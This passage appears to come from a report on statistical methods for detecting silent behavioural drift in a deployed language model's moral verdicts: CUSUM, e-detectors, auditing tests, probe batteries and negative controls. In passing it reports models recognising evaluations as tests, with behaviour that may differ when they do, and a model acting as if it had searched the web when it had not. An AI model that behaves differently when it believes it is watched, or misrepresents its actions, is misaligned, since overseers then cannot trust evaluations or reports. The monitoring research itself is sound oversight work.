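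With h = 11.5, the guarantee is 100,000 probes between false alarms, but the Brownian formula gives about 38 million, which is more than 500 years at 200 probes a day. An operator who wants 100,000 can therefore set h much lower. Replacing ln γ with ln(γD), as Ramtin and colleagues do for small shifts, cuts the estimated delay from 4,240 probes to about 2,050. The floor at zero accounts for the rest of the gap between the simple formula and the Brownian one, because it stops unlucky early verdicts from pulling the sum below its starting point. For a shift of this size, the two formulas would agree to within 10% only if γ were around 10³⁰.

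Because the verdicts move the sum in jumps, the sum usually overshoots the limit slightly, so the exact value of h is a little under 5.6. Steiner and colleagues describe calculating it by dividing the range from zero to h into a few hundred steps, listing the probability of moving from each step to every other, and solving the resulting equations for the average time to an alarm.

Increasing γ adds fairly little delay. The delay is about 900 probes when γ is 10,000, 1,700 when it is 100,000, and 2,500 when it is a million. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 800 probes, or four days. An operator who has to investigate every false alarm would probably accept four more days of delay to have one every 500 days instead of every 50.

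A false alarm can still come well before the 500-day average. Lucas and Saccucci found that the time to a false alarm on a related chart nearly follows a geometric distribution, so the risk is about the same every day, and CUSUM behaves similarly. With γ = 100,000 and 200 probes a day, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is about 50%.

### What the size of the shift does to the delay

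The table uses γ = 100,000 throughout and assumes that the operator has tuned CUSUM to the shift that actually occurs.

| "Wrong" rate falls from 80% to | D | ln γ / D | Delay from the Brownian formulas | Days at 200 probes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0282 | 410 | 240 | 1.2 |
| 77% | 0.0027 | 4,240 | 1,700 | 8.5 |
| 78.5% | 0.0007 | 16,700 | 4,800 | 24 |

Halving a small shift divides D by about four, because D depends on the square of the shift. By the simple formula, the delay therefore roughly quadruples, from 4,240 to 16,700. By the more accurate formulas, it rises by a factor of 2.8, because the smaller shift also allows a lower limit, 4.3 instead of 5.6, for the same false-alarm interval. If the operator left the limit at 5.6 and changed only the scores, both the delay and the time between false alarms would quadruple.

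The operator rarely knows the size of a shift in advance, and a CUSUM tuned to the wrong size is slower. Suppose that the operator expects a fall to 70%. The scores are then −0.134 for "wrong" and +0.405 for anything else. If the rate really falls to 77%, the average score is

0.77 × (−0.134) + 0.23 × 0.405 ≈ −0.0096.

The average step is negative, so the sum tends to fall even though the model has changed. The chart will still signal eventually, because chance runs of "not wrong" verdicts are more common than before, but it takes about 3,800 probes instead of 1,700. A chart tuned to 77% is delayed less when the rate falls to 70%, taking about 360 probes instead of 240.

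The average score changes sign at 75.2% here, roughly halfway between the baseline and the rate the chart is tuned to. Factory charts for normally distributed measurements also use the midpoint. They subtract a *reference value* from each standardized deviation before adding the result to the sum, and Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives half the target shift as the best choice.

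Since the losses are so unequal, it makes sense to tune a monitor to the smallest shift that would justify an investigation. A chart tuned to detect a fall barely responds to a rise, so detecting both takes two charts, and each adds false alarms. Some other detectors, including those built from e-processes, do not require a specified shift size.

### Moving averages and Shiryaev–Roberts

An *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, combines recent and older results in a different way. Each new value is

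zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁,

where xₜ is the latest observation and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The influence of an observation fades steadily as newer ones arrive. With λ = 1 only the latest observation counts, which makes the chart a Shewhart chart.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the three charts. Each figure is the average number of observations before an alarm, with λ = 0.2 for the EWMA.

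| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

An observation can be a single measurement or the average of a batch. For a monitor that plots one average a day from 200 probes, a drop from 80% to 77% is a shift of about one standard deviation of that average. The CUSUM and EWMA detect a shift of that size about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, but the Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a very large shift. Some factories therefore run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together.

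Like CUSUM, an EWMA has to be tuned to the size of the expected shift. Lucas and Saccucci compared values of the weight λ on charts that averaged 500 observations between false alarms. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, λ = 0.03 gave an alarm after 77 observations on average and λ = 0.25 after 170. For a shift of three standard deviations, λ = 0.25 was faster, averaging 2.3 observations against 4.0 for λ = 0.03.

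In practice, an EWMA is easier to interpret than a CUSUM. An EWMA value of 77.4% is an estimate of the current rate of "wrong" verdicts, whereas a CUSUM value of 3.1 means little on its own. However, CUSUM has the stronger theoretical guarantee, and a monitor can calculate both statistics from the same verdicts.

The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* uses the same likelihood ratios as CUSUM. CUSUM keeps the evidence from the most favourable starting point, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence from every possible starting point. Its statistic is

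Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × Λₜ,

where R₀ = 0 and Λₜ is the likelihood ratio of the latest observation, without the logarithm. An alarm follows when Rₜ reaches a limit. The procedure minimizes the average delay for a change that comes long after monitoring began, when the operator has restarted the detector after each false alarm along the way. This arguably describes a deployed model better than Lorden's worst case does.

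The choice between Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM makes little practical difference at the shift sizes considered here. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and γ = 10,000, Moustakides and colleagues found that Shiryaev–Roberts detects a distant change in 516 observations on average, and CUSUM in 531. In the worst case, Shiryaev–Roberts takes 684 and CUSUM takes 605. The difference is larger for a shift of only 0.01 standard deviations, where Shiryaev–Roberts takes 3,961 observations and CUSUM 4,713 for a distant change, and 7,227 and 5,637 in the worst case. For a shift of one standard deviation, their delays differ by at most one observation.

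### When verdicts are not independent draws from a known distribution

The delays calculated above all assume that the verdicts are independent and that the baseline is known exactly. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that ordinary use of a deployed model undermines both assumptions. Xie represents each interaction as a prompt with its context, the model's reply, and any feedback from a user or a tool. The next prompt can depend on everything that came before, because users react to earlier replies and tools return their results to the conversation. The distribution of the reply then depends on the prompt and the whole history.

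In this framework, a monitor still scores each interaction and raises an alarm when a statistic calculated from the scores crosses a limit. But the baseline is now a set of conditional distributions, one for each possible history. If users begin asking about harder cases, the share of "wrong" verdicts may change even though the model is the same. After a real change, the new distribution may also keep moving instead of settling at 77%. Xie describes these problems but does not test a detector on them.

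The theory extends to some dependent data. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a 1998 result by Tze Leung Lai that Lorden's lower bound on the delay still holds if the average evidence per observation converges to a positive constant after the change and one further condition is met. But to run the corresponding CUSUM, a monitor has to calculate the probability of each reply given the full history, and nobody has a model of conversations with real users that provides those probabilities.

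A monitor that sends its own probes from a fixed battery, each in a new conversation, avoids most of these difficulties because users cannot influence the questions and earlier replies cannot influence later ones. But the baseline rate is still an estimate, and CUSUM is very sensitive to errors in it. If the approved model's true rate is 79% and the monitor uses 80%, the false-alarm interval falls from 100,000 probes to about 12,000. Even 10,000 calibration answers leave a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and overestimating the rate by that much cuts the interval to about 38,000 probes. Underestimating the rate makes false alarms rarer but real changes slower to detect.

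Disturbances shared by many probes have a similar effect. The share of "wrong" verdicts in a day's 200 probes varies by about 2.8 points through sampling alone. Suppose that differences between servers add day-to-day variation of the same size. This is pessimistic but possible, given the gaps of up to three points that Kaplan measured. The variance then doubles, and a control limit chosen for independent verdicts gives a false alarm roughly every 50 days (10,000 probes) instead of every 500 days.

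With a longer run of answers from the approved model, the operator could set the limit more realistically by drawing whole days at random from that run, feeding them through the CUSUM, and counting the false alarms. Drawing whole days preserves the disturbances that answers from the same day share. Shuffling individual answers would break those disturbances up and make the chart look more reliable than it is.

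## What if the size and direction of the shift are unknown?

CUSUM works best when the operator can specify the expected change in advance, such as a fall in the "wrong" rate from 80% to 77%. But the operator doesn't know what a silent update will change. It might make the model stricter or more lenient, by one percentage point or by ten, or it might change only a different verdict.

An operator could try to detect a shift of any size or direction by testing, after each new batch, whether all the answers collected so far differ from the baseline at the 5% significance level, and raising an alarm if they do. False alarms build up with this method too, though more slowly than with a daily test on fresh answers. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and about 37% after a hundred. If testing never stops, a false alarm is certain, because random variation eventually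 carries the average past any limit set at a fixed number of standard errors.

Li measured this effect on simulated streams of judge scores. The paper used what it calls the industry default, a significance test on a rolling window, repeated after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the drift-free streams for assistant replies and 67% of those for summaries, even though each stream had only 240 observations. When the judge for the replies did change, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs.

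### Betting against the baseline

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that an operator can check as often as they like. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and, before each verdict, bets that the model has changed. If the baseline still holds, the odds are fair, so no strategy makes money on average. If the gambler's wealth grows large, the model has probably changed.

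Suppose a gambler bets on verdicts about the act that the approved model calls wrong 80% of the time. A "not wrong" verdict multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.4, and a "wrong" verdict multiplies it by 0.9. The bet is fair because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If the verdicts alternate, starting with "wrong", the wealth goes from 1 to 0.90, 1.26, 1.13, 1.59 and 1.43.

The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that if nothing has changed, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This result is called *Ville's inequality*. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This is because gamblers who stop on reaching 20 still have an average wealth of at most one, and the average would be higher if more than one in 20 of them reached 20.

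Each bet has the form

multiplier = 1 + λ(x − 0.2),

where x is 1 for a "not wrong" verdict and 0 for a "wrong" one, and λ is the stake. The bet above has λ = 0.5. Its multipliers are also the likelihood ratios for a fall to 72%, since 0.28/0.20 = 1.4 and 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. A stake of 0.1875 gives the likelihood ratios for a fall to 77%, and their logarithms are the CUSUM scores. Choosing a stake is therefore a guess about the size of the shift, and a negative stake is a bet that the model has become stricter.

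The gambler can use all the earlier verdicts to choose a new stake before each probe, and the bets remain fair. The stakes can therefore adapt to the size and direction of a shift as verdicts come in. Another option is to split the starting money between two gamblers who bet in opposite directions. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that an average of such measures of evidence is valid however strongly they depend on one another. If one gambler loses everything, though, the other must multiply its money by 40 to bring the average to 20.

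Li's check on judge models ran ten of these processes, one in each direction for each of five qualities, and raised an alarm if any of them reached 100. This kept the total chance of a false alarm below 10%, and the measured rate was 3%. Li also tried a Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, with its alarm limit set on 60 drift-free streams. On the assistant replies, it detected the switch to the more lenient judge in only 8% of runs, while the betting method detected it in nearly all runs. CUSUM's optimality doesn't help here, because it depends on knowing the size of the shift.

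### Comparing an old model with a new one

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used betting to test whether a model's behaviour has changed. They intended the test for developers who keep fine-tuning a model and for regulators who have certified a model and can now reach it only through an API.

The test sends every prompt to both the approved model and the current one. A scoring function rates each reply from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. If the approved model's reply scores b and the current model's scores b′, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

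(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Here φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to give higher values to scores typical of the approved model. If φ(b) = 0.10 and φ(b′) = −0.05, the numerator is 1.15. Because the network retrains after each batch, it can detect changes in the extremes of the distribution as well as in the average. Its output stays between −½ and ½, so no single prompt can reduce the gambler's wealth to zero.

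The *tolerance*, ε, is the amount of change the operator will accept. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two models' score distributions is at most ε, where the distance is the largest average gap between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could produce. If the null hypothesis is true, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the wealth cannot grow on average. Setting ε = 0 tests for any change.

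Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) by fine-tuning them on unsafe replies, and saved ten corrupted checkpoints of each. They tested each checkpoint against its original 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per test, ε = 0 and α = 5%. The tests detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and needed fewer prompts to detect more distant ones.

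In comparisons of each original model with itself, false positives stayed below 5%. In a further check of the ten Llama checkpoints, one had a false positive rate of 8% and the rest had no false positives. These rates come from 24 runs each, and a test with a true false positive rate of 10% would have about an 8% chance of producing none in that many runs. The mathematical guarantee is therefore stronger evidence than the measured rates.

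They also fine-tuned Llama on five sets of tasks chosen without regard to toxicity, and toxicity rose each time. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a model tuned to refuse less. For this experiment they set ε to 0.0038, the distance they had measured between Llama at its usual sampling settings and at different ones. The test still detected all five versions. In a separate experiment on translation quality, the test distinguished Llama from a specialist multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

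These experiments did not measure moral verdicts, and a small shift in yes/no verdicts would be much harder to detect. If the old model outputs "wrong" 80% of the time and the new one 77%, the best bet adds about 0.0013 per prompt to the logarithm of the wealth. That is half the growth possible with a known baseline, because both models' answers are now random. Reaching a wealth of 20 would take about 2,250 prompts, or 4,500 calls.

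A tolerance of 0.0038 would make this shift practically undetectable, because the deduction for each prompt would exceed what the bet adds to the logarithm. Yet the two models can be as much as 0.03 apart by the formal definition, well outside the tolerance. For small shifts, the gain from betting depends on the square of the distance, while the deduction for tolerance is ε. The paper's guarantee of eventual detection assumes that the gain exceeds the deduction, which no bet could achieve here.

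The method also needs the old model. An API customer who lost access to it would have to work from stored answers and could use each only once.

### From a single test to continuous monitoring

A test of this kind has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. A detector with a false-alarm interval has a weaker guarantee, because it will keep raising false alarms for as long as it runs, and the operator controls only the average time between them.

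The test's stronger guarantee suits a single question, such as whether yesterday's update changed the model, better than it suits indefinite monitoring, because a gambler who keeps betting on a change loses money until one happens. A gambler who bets on a fall to 77% reaches a wealth of 20 after about 1,100 probes if the fall happens on the first day. If it happens after a month of normal answers, the wealth has already shrunk to less than a millionth, and reaching 20 takes about 6,900 more probes, or five weeks. A gambler who adapts the stake loses less while nothing changes, but reacts slowly when a change comes, because the estimate of the shift still includes all the normal answers.

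Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet with every probe. Each new bet begins with one fresh unit, and the detector adds up the wealth of all of them. If Lₜ is the multiplier for the latest verdict, the total is

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × Lₜ.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts formula with a betting multiplier in place of the likelihood ratio. With multipliers of 1.4 and 0.9, the two methods give:

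| Verdict | One bet from the start | Total of bets started at every probe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Not wrong | 1.26 | 2.66 |
| Wrong | 1.13 | 3.29 |
| Not wrong | 1.59 | 6.01 |
| Wrong | 1.43 | 6.31 |

After five probes the gambler has put in five units, so on an unchanged model the total would average five. An *e-detector* is any statistic whose average value on an unchanged model, whenever the operator stops, is at most the average number of probes so far. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 100,000, the gambler must have put in at least 100,000 units on average by then, so the false-alarm interval is at least 100,000 probes.

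Keeping only the largest bet instead of the total gives a version of CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the total when the baseline is uncertain, because with the same limit it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM. When the baseline is known exactly, the total's false-alarm interval is only slightly longer than its limit. CUSUM with the equivalent limit gives far fewer false alarms than the operator asked for.

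The guarantee holds as long as the next verdict gives the gambler no advantage, whatever has happened so far, so the verdicts need not be independent and the baseline need not be constant. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as the first methods with a provable false-alarm interval for many problems where the form of the distribution is unknown. Shin and colleagues tested their e-detector on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average margin before any improvement was −1 or worse. With a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

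An operator monitoring moral verdicts could use this freedom to allow for an imperfect baseline, by assuming that the approved model returns "not wrong" at most 21% of the time rather than exactly 20%. The false-alarm guarantee would then still hold despite calibration errors and server effects of up to one percentage point. But each probe would provide less than half as much evidence of a rise to 23%, so detecting it would take more than twice as long.

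Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise between a test and a detector. Later bets start with less and less money, so that all the starting amounts add up to at most one unit. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is again at most α, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For example, an operator could start one bet a day and give the bet on day j a starting amount of 1/(j(j + 1)). After a normal year followed by a fall to 77%, the total would take about 5,500 probes, or 27 days, to reach 20. A single bet placed at the start would take about a year.

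### Estimating the size of the shift

An operator who does not know the size of the shift can average several e-detectors with different stakes, and the average is also an e-detector. Six sizes of shift in each direction make twelve bets. If only one suits the real shift and the others are worthless, that one has to reach twelve times the usual limit before the average raises an alarm. For a fall to 77%, this adds at most about 900 probes, or four and a half days. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, the number of bets needed depends on the alarm limit and on how close the changes of interest are to the baseline.

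The older solution is the *generalised likelihood ratio*. For each possible starting point, the monitor finds the rate of "wrong" verdicts that best fits the data since then and calculates the log-likelihood ratio for that rate. The statistic is the largest of these values. For example, if 1,540 of the last 2,000 verdicts are "wrong", the best-fitting rate is 77%, and the log-likelihood ratio for that stretch is 2,000 × 0.0027 ≈ 5.4. MaxSPRT, a method from vaccine-safety monitoring, also uses the best-fitting rate.

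Fitting the "wrong" rate to the same verdicts used to test it exaggerates the evidence. After a single "not wrong" verdict, the best-fitting "wrong" rate is zero and the likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5. After a single "wrong" verdict, the best-fitting rate is 100% and the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25. On an unchanged model, the ratio therefore averages 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. A gambler who chose the stake after seeing the verdict would likewise double their money on average, whereas a fair bet would return, on average, only the amount staked.

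The operator can compensate with a higher limit, but setting it usually requires simulations from a well-known baseline. Computation also becomes harder over time, because every probe adds possible starting points for the shift. Shin and colleagues note that monitors often search only a recent window of data, and the best window length depends on the unknown size of the shift. A gambler who estimates the rate only from earlier verdicts avoids the exaggeration.

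### Learning what has changed

So far the monitor has tracked one number per answer, but a model's written replies can change in many other ways. The model might begin to appeal to the law more often, or to list both sides without reaching a conclusion. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents an e-detector that learns what to look for as the data arrive.

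At each step, the method estimates when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to distinguish items before that point from items after it. The classifier then scores the next item. The gambler's return is this score minus the average score of a calibration set of items collected before monitoring began. One version trains the classifier on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Another has a language model propose yes/no questions about what may have changed, and uses the answers instead. A third averages the detectors from both.

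The calibration set only approximates the baseline, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the false-alarm interval reaches its target as the set grows without limit. In simulations, 30 calibration items were enough to reach nearly every target up to 10,000 observations.

They tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and notes from an AI scribe, a program that drafts doctors' records of patient visits. The share of reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88% at the change. The version that proposed questions found this change fastest and came close to a detector that had been given the true difference between the two sets of reviews. A fixed monitor with a written description of the right topic was slow, so knowing what will change is of limited use if the monitor measures it badly.

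The scribe data came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, and covered the 60 days on either side of a real model update. The vendor disclosed little about the update beyond its date. Every adaptive method detected the change faster than every fixed one, and those that used embeddings did best. The learned questions were slower but more informative. They showed that doctors were deleting a smaller amount of unnecessary material from the drafts, which matched what many of them reported.

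The shifts in the reviews and photographs were between 36 and 65 percentage points, and the streams contained a few hundred items. With thirty calibration answers, an estimated "wrong" rate of 80% would have a standard error of about seven points, so a monitor would need thousands of calibration answers to detect a three-point fall. The language model that answers the proposed questions must also stay the same, like any judge model.

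### Watching several values at once

Suppose a battery measures 20 values, with a separate detector for each. If each detector gives a false alarm once in 500 days on average, the battery gives one about every 25 days. The operator can restore the 500-day interval for the battery by making each detector's interval 20 times as long. In general, correcting for K streams in this way raises each detector's alarm limit by about ln K on the log scale and lengthens the detection delay by about ln K / D. For K = 20 and D = 0.0027, the added delay is about 1,100 probes in the affected stream.

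With 200 probes a day for each value, the delay in detecting a fall from 80% to 77% rises from eight and a half days to 14. The delay grows much more if the operator can send only 200 probes a day in total. Each value then gets ten, and detecting the same fall takes about 170 days with one false alarm every 500 days.

Pooling all the answers into one average would help if every value moved together. But if only one of the 20 values moved by three points, the average would move by 0.15 points and the shift would be almost undetectable. Li found the same problem in simulations where quality fell in only one topic. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected a mild fall, but one that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same number of expensive judge calls. An operator can also average the e-detectors for all the values, so that evidence from several values adds up. One value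 can still trigger the alarm alone if its e-detector reaches 20 times the usual limit.

An alarm from this average does not identify which values have changed. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the usual standard for a list of changed values, the *false discovery rate*, cannot apply here. This rate is the expected share of reported changes that are false. Any detector with a finite false-alarm interval eventually raises an alarm on an unchanged model, and every change reported at that moment is false.

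They propose a limit on the false discovery rate that grows in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. If the limit is 1/100,000 per round, and each round has one probe for each value, an operator who monitors for 10,000 rounds on average has a false discovery rate of at most 10%. Their procedure also lowers the threshold when several values show evidence of change. With 20 values, a single value needs an e-detector of 2 million to be flagged alone, but four values flagged together need only 500,000 each. For three-point falls from 80%, the lower threshold takes about 500 fewer probes per value to reach.

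## Which behaviours should serve as the reference, and may the baseline move?

All these detectors compare new answers with a baseline, so the operator has to choose the questions that define it. The *reference behaviour set* consists of the monitor's probes and the approved model's answers to them. Its contents limit what the monitor can detect, since probes about lying and theft will not reveal a change in the model's answers about assisted dying. The operator also has to decide whether the baseline stays fixed during deployment or follows the model's recent answers.

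### Fixed probes, live traffic and replayed conversations

Asking a fixed set of questions separates changes in the model from changes in what people ask it. Cen and colleagues (2025) used a fixed set of more than 12,000 survey questions in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*.

But such questions rarely resemble ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conversation transcripts and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. It classed about 99% or more of the transcripts in every set of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. If a model always behaves a little better in tests,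 the difference cancels when the monitor compares one month with another, but a battery of obvious tests will miss a shift that appears only when the model thinks a question is real.

Live traffic avoids this problem, but the mix of questions changes over time. Suppose a model condemns one act 20% of the time and everything else 80%. If a news story raises that act's share of moral questions from 5% to 10%, the overall rate of condemnation falls from 77% to 74% with no change in the model. Language also affects verdicts. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave nine models the same dilemmas in English and Chinese. Changing the language of the dilemma moved the share of condemning verdicts by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and changing the language the model reasoned in moved it by 7.2.

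An operator can adjust for topic and language by comparing conversations that match on both, but can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain part of this variation.

The reference can also be a fixed set of questions from real users. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of these replays as tests, nearly the same share as for live conversations. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, but OpenAI says the technique can be applied to any property of a deployed model. A monitor of moral verdicts could store several thousand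 conversations in which users ask for a moral judgment and replay them every week.

Replays can still differ from production. The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was in how often the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the production system. In a drift monitor, a constant difference of this kind would cancel out, but the replays would not show a change confined to the production system.

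As stored conversations age, they also cover less and less of what people currently ask, though they can still show that a model has changed. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 through recent OpenAI models. The results predicted real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three on average. In categories related to tool use and longer tasks, which are rare in those older chats, the errors were about 37 times as large as in other categories.

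Fixed questions are better than live traffic for detecting a shift of a few points. Some of them should be replayed conversations, so that they are not all obvious tests. Live traffic is more useful for finding topics that the fixed questions don't cover.

### Which dilemmas reveal a small shift

As before, if the rate p of "wrong" answers shifts by a small amount δ, the evidence per probe is D ≈ δ² / (2p(1 − p)), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a single answer. Which dilemmas are most informative therefore depends on how δ varies with p.

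Suppose first that an update moves the model's underlying stance by the same amount on every dilemma. On a logistic scale, p = σ(θ), where θ is the stance. If θ moves by Δ, the rate moves by about p(1 − p)Δ, because the logistic curve is steepest at 50% and nearly flat at the ends. Substituting this for δ gives

D ≈ p(1 − p)Δ² / 2,

which is largest at p = 50%. A dilemma on which the model is evenly divided is noisier than any other, but its rate moves so much further that it still gives the most evidence.

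Now suppose every rate falls by the same number of percentage points. Then δ is constant and only the noise varies, so the most informative dilemmas are those with rates near 0% or 100%. The table compares the two cases, with Δ set at 0.178 so that both lower an 80% rate to 77%.

| Baseline "wrong" rate | New rate after an equal shift in stance | D | New rate after an equal fall in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
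| 50% | 45.6% | 0.0040 | 47% | 0.0018 |
| 80% | 77% | 0.0027 | 77% | 0.0027 |
| 95% | 94.1% | 0.0008 | 92% | 0.0081 |
| 99% | 98.8% | 0.0002 | 96% | 0.0259 |

If the model's stance shifts by the same amount in log-odds on every dilemma, one answer to a dilemma it splits evenly gives as much evidence of the shift as 22 answers to a dilemma where it chooses the same side 99% of the time. If those rates instead fall by the same number of percentage points, one answer to the 99% dilemma gives as much evidence as 14 answers to the evenly split one.

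The first case is a natural way to represent fine-tuning that makes a model slightly more lenient in general. Few updates would lower every rate by exactly three points, but misrouting a small share of requests has a similar effect. If 3.75% of requests reach a faulty server whose replies never condemn anything, rates of 80% and 99% fall to 77% and 95.3%, while a rate of 50% falls only to 48.1%. Partial faults do occur. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

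Chauvin and colleagues also reach the first result by a different route, from the way a language model chooses its next token. When only two tokens are in contention, their measure of how easily a test can detect a change reduces to

p(1 − p)(Δz/τ)²,

where Δz is the change in the gap between the two tokens' scores and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is. This is twice the D above, with Δ = Δz/τ, so lowering the temperature magnifies the shift. At a temperature of 1, a shift of 0.178 moves an evenly divided dilemma from 50% to 45.6%. At 0.1, the same shift moves it to 14%. But a dilemma that stands at 80% at a temperature of 1 gives practically the same answer every time at 0.1, both before and after the shift. A battery run at low temperature is therefore extremely sensitive on exact ties and blind elsewhere. The theory covers only the first token of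 a reply, so it does not apply directly to a model that reasons before giving its verdict.

Ties do not carry over well from one model to another. When Chauvin and colleagues looked for ties using very short meaningless prompts, a tie on one endpoint raised the odds of a tie on another by a factor of 2.4 if both served the same model, but only 1.07 if they served different models. Ties on moral dilemmas may carry over better, since the same questions are hard for many models, but an operator should still select near-ties again after each approved update.

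Selecting dilemmas by their trial answers can mislead the operator. With 20 trial answers per dilemma, an estimated rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points, so a dilemma that looks evenly divided may have a true rate of 65%. The operator should use one set of answers to choose the dilemmas and a fresh set to estimate their baseline rates.

### Settled cases and negative controls

A battery also needs settled cases, on which the approved model almost always gives the same verdict. These are the most sensitive to partial faults. If a model fails to condemn the torture of prisoners in 1% of its replies instead of 0.1%, ten times as many people receive the alarming answer. Each probe gives about five times as much evidence of this change as of a fall from 80% to 77%. The baseline is harder to establish, though, because 1,000 calibration answers would contain only about one exception.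 Settled cases also mainly detect falls, since a rate of 99.9% has almost no room to rise.

An operator who does not know which kind of shift to expect can split the battery between two kinds of probe. With half the probes at a baseline of 50% and half at 99%, the average evidence per probe is 0.0021 after an equal shift in stance and 0.0139 after an equal fall in points. Each figure is about half of what the best single choice would give, whereas a battery made up entirely of the wrong kind would lose more than 90%. The split works only if the monitor scores each answer against that dilemma's own baseline. If the monitor instead charted the total number of "wrong" verdicts, it would lose about three-quarters of the evidence after an equal fall in points, because noise from the 50% dilemmas would obscure the signal from the 99% ones.

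*Negative controls* are quantities that should not move, and the operator watches them to find errors in the monitoring itself. Epidemiologists use them to expose false signals in drug-safety data. In a battery of moral dilemmas, they can be non-moral questions in the same format, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. If an update makes the model less likely to say "yes", or a parser starts dropping some replies, the controls should move along with the moral verdicts.

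The controls should have baseline rates similar to those of the dilemmas, so that they are sensitive enough to react to a small push. The model's answer to whether two and two make four would hardly change under a small push towards "no", for the same reason that its answer to a settled dilemma hardly changes under a small shift in stance. Questions of taste or classification are better controls than difficult factual questions, which a more capable model may legitimately answer differently. Movement in the controls does not prove that the moral verdicts are unchanged, because a broad change in the model could affect both.

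### Why one average is not enough

Training can move a model's stance in different directions on different topics. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four open models through training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. At successive checkpoints they asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. Each question was asked five times, and GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive of, opposed to or neutral towards the topic.

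They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. They used two datasets: WildChat, the public conversations that Sheahan and Carroll later used, and Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks. People use both to teach models to follow instructions, yet both changed the models' stances. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral replies by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 15 points.

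They then applied three methods that learn from pairs of replies, one of them marked as better: proximal policy optimization (PPO), direct preference optimization (DPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO). Stances changed much less with two popular datasets. Bhatia and colleagues describe this drift as minimal, but it was often large compared with a three-point shift. In one run, SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points.

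To see what stronger signals would do, they generated pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. In the runs on the two smallest models that started from WildChat, PPO never moved any share by more than 14 points, while SimPO moved one by 43 and DPO moved one by 90. The 90-point change was a rise in opposition to abortion. It came from the Llama run that rewarded opposing replies, whose results varied widely by topic:

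| Topic | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −85 | +90 |
| Climate action | −40 | −17 | +57 |
| Family and relationships | +18 | −38 | +20 |
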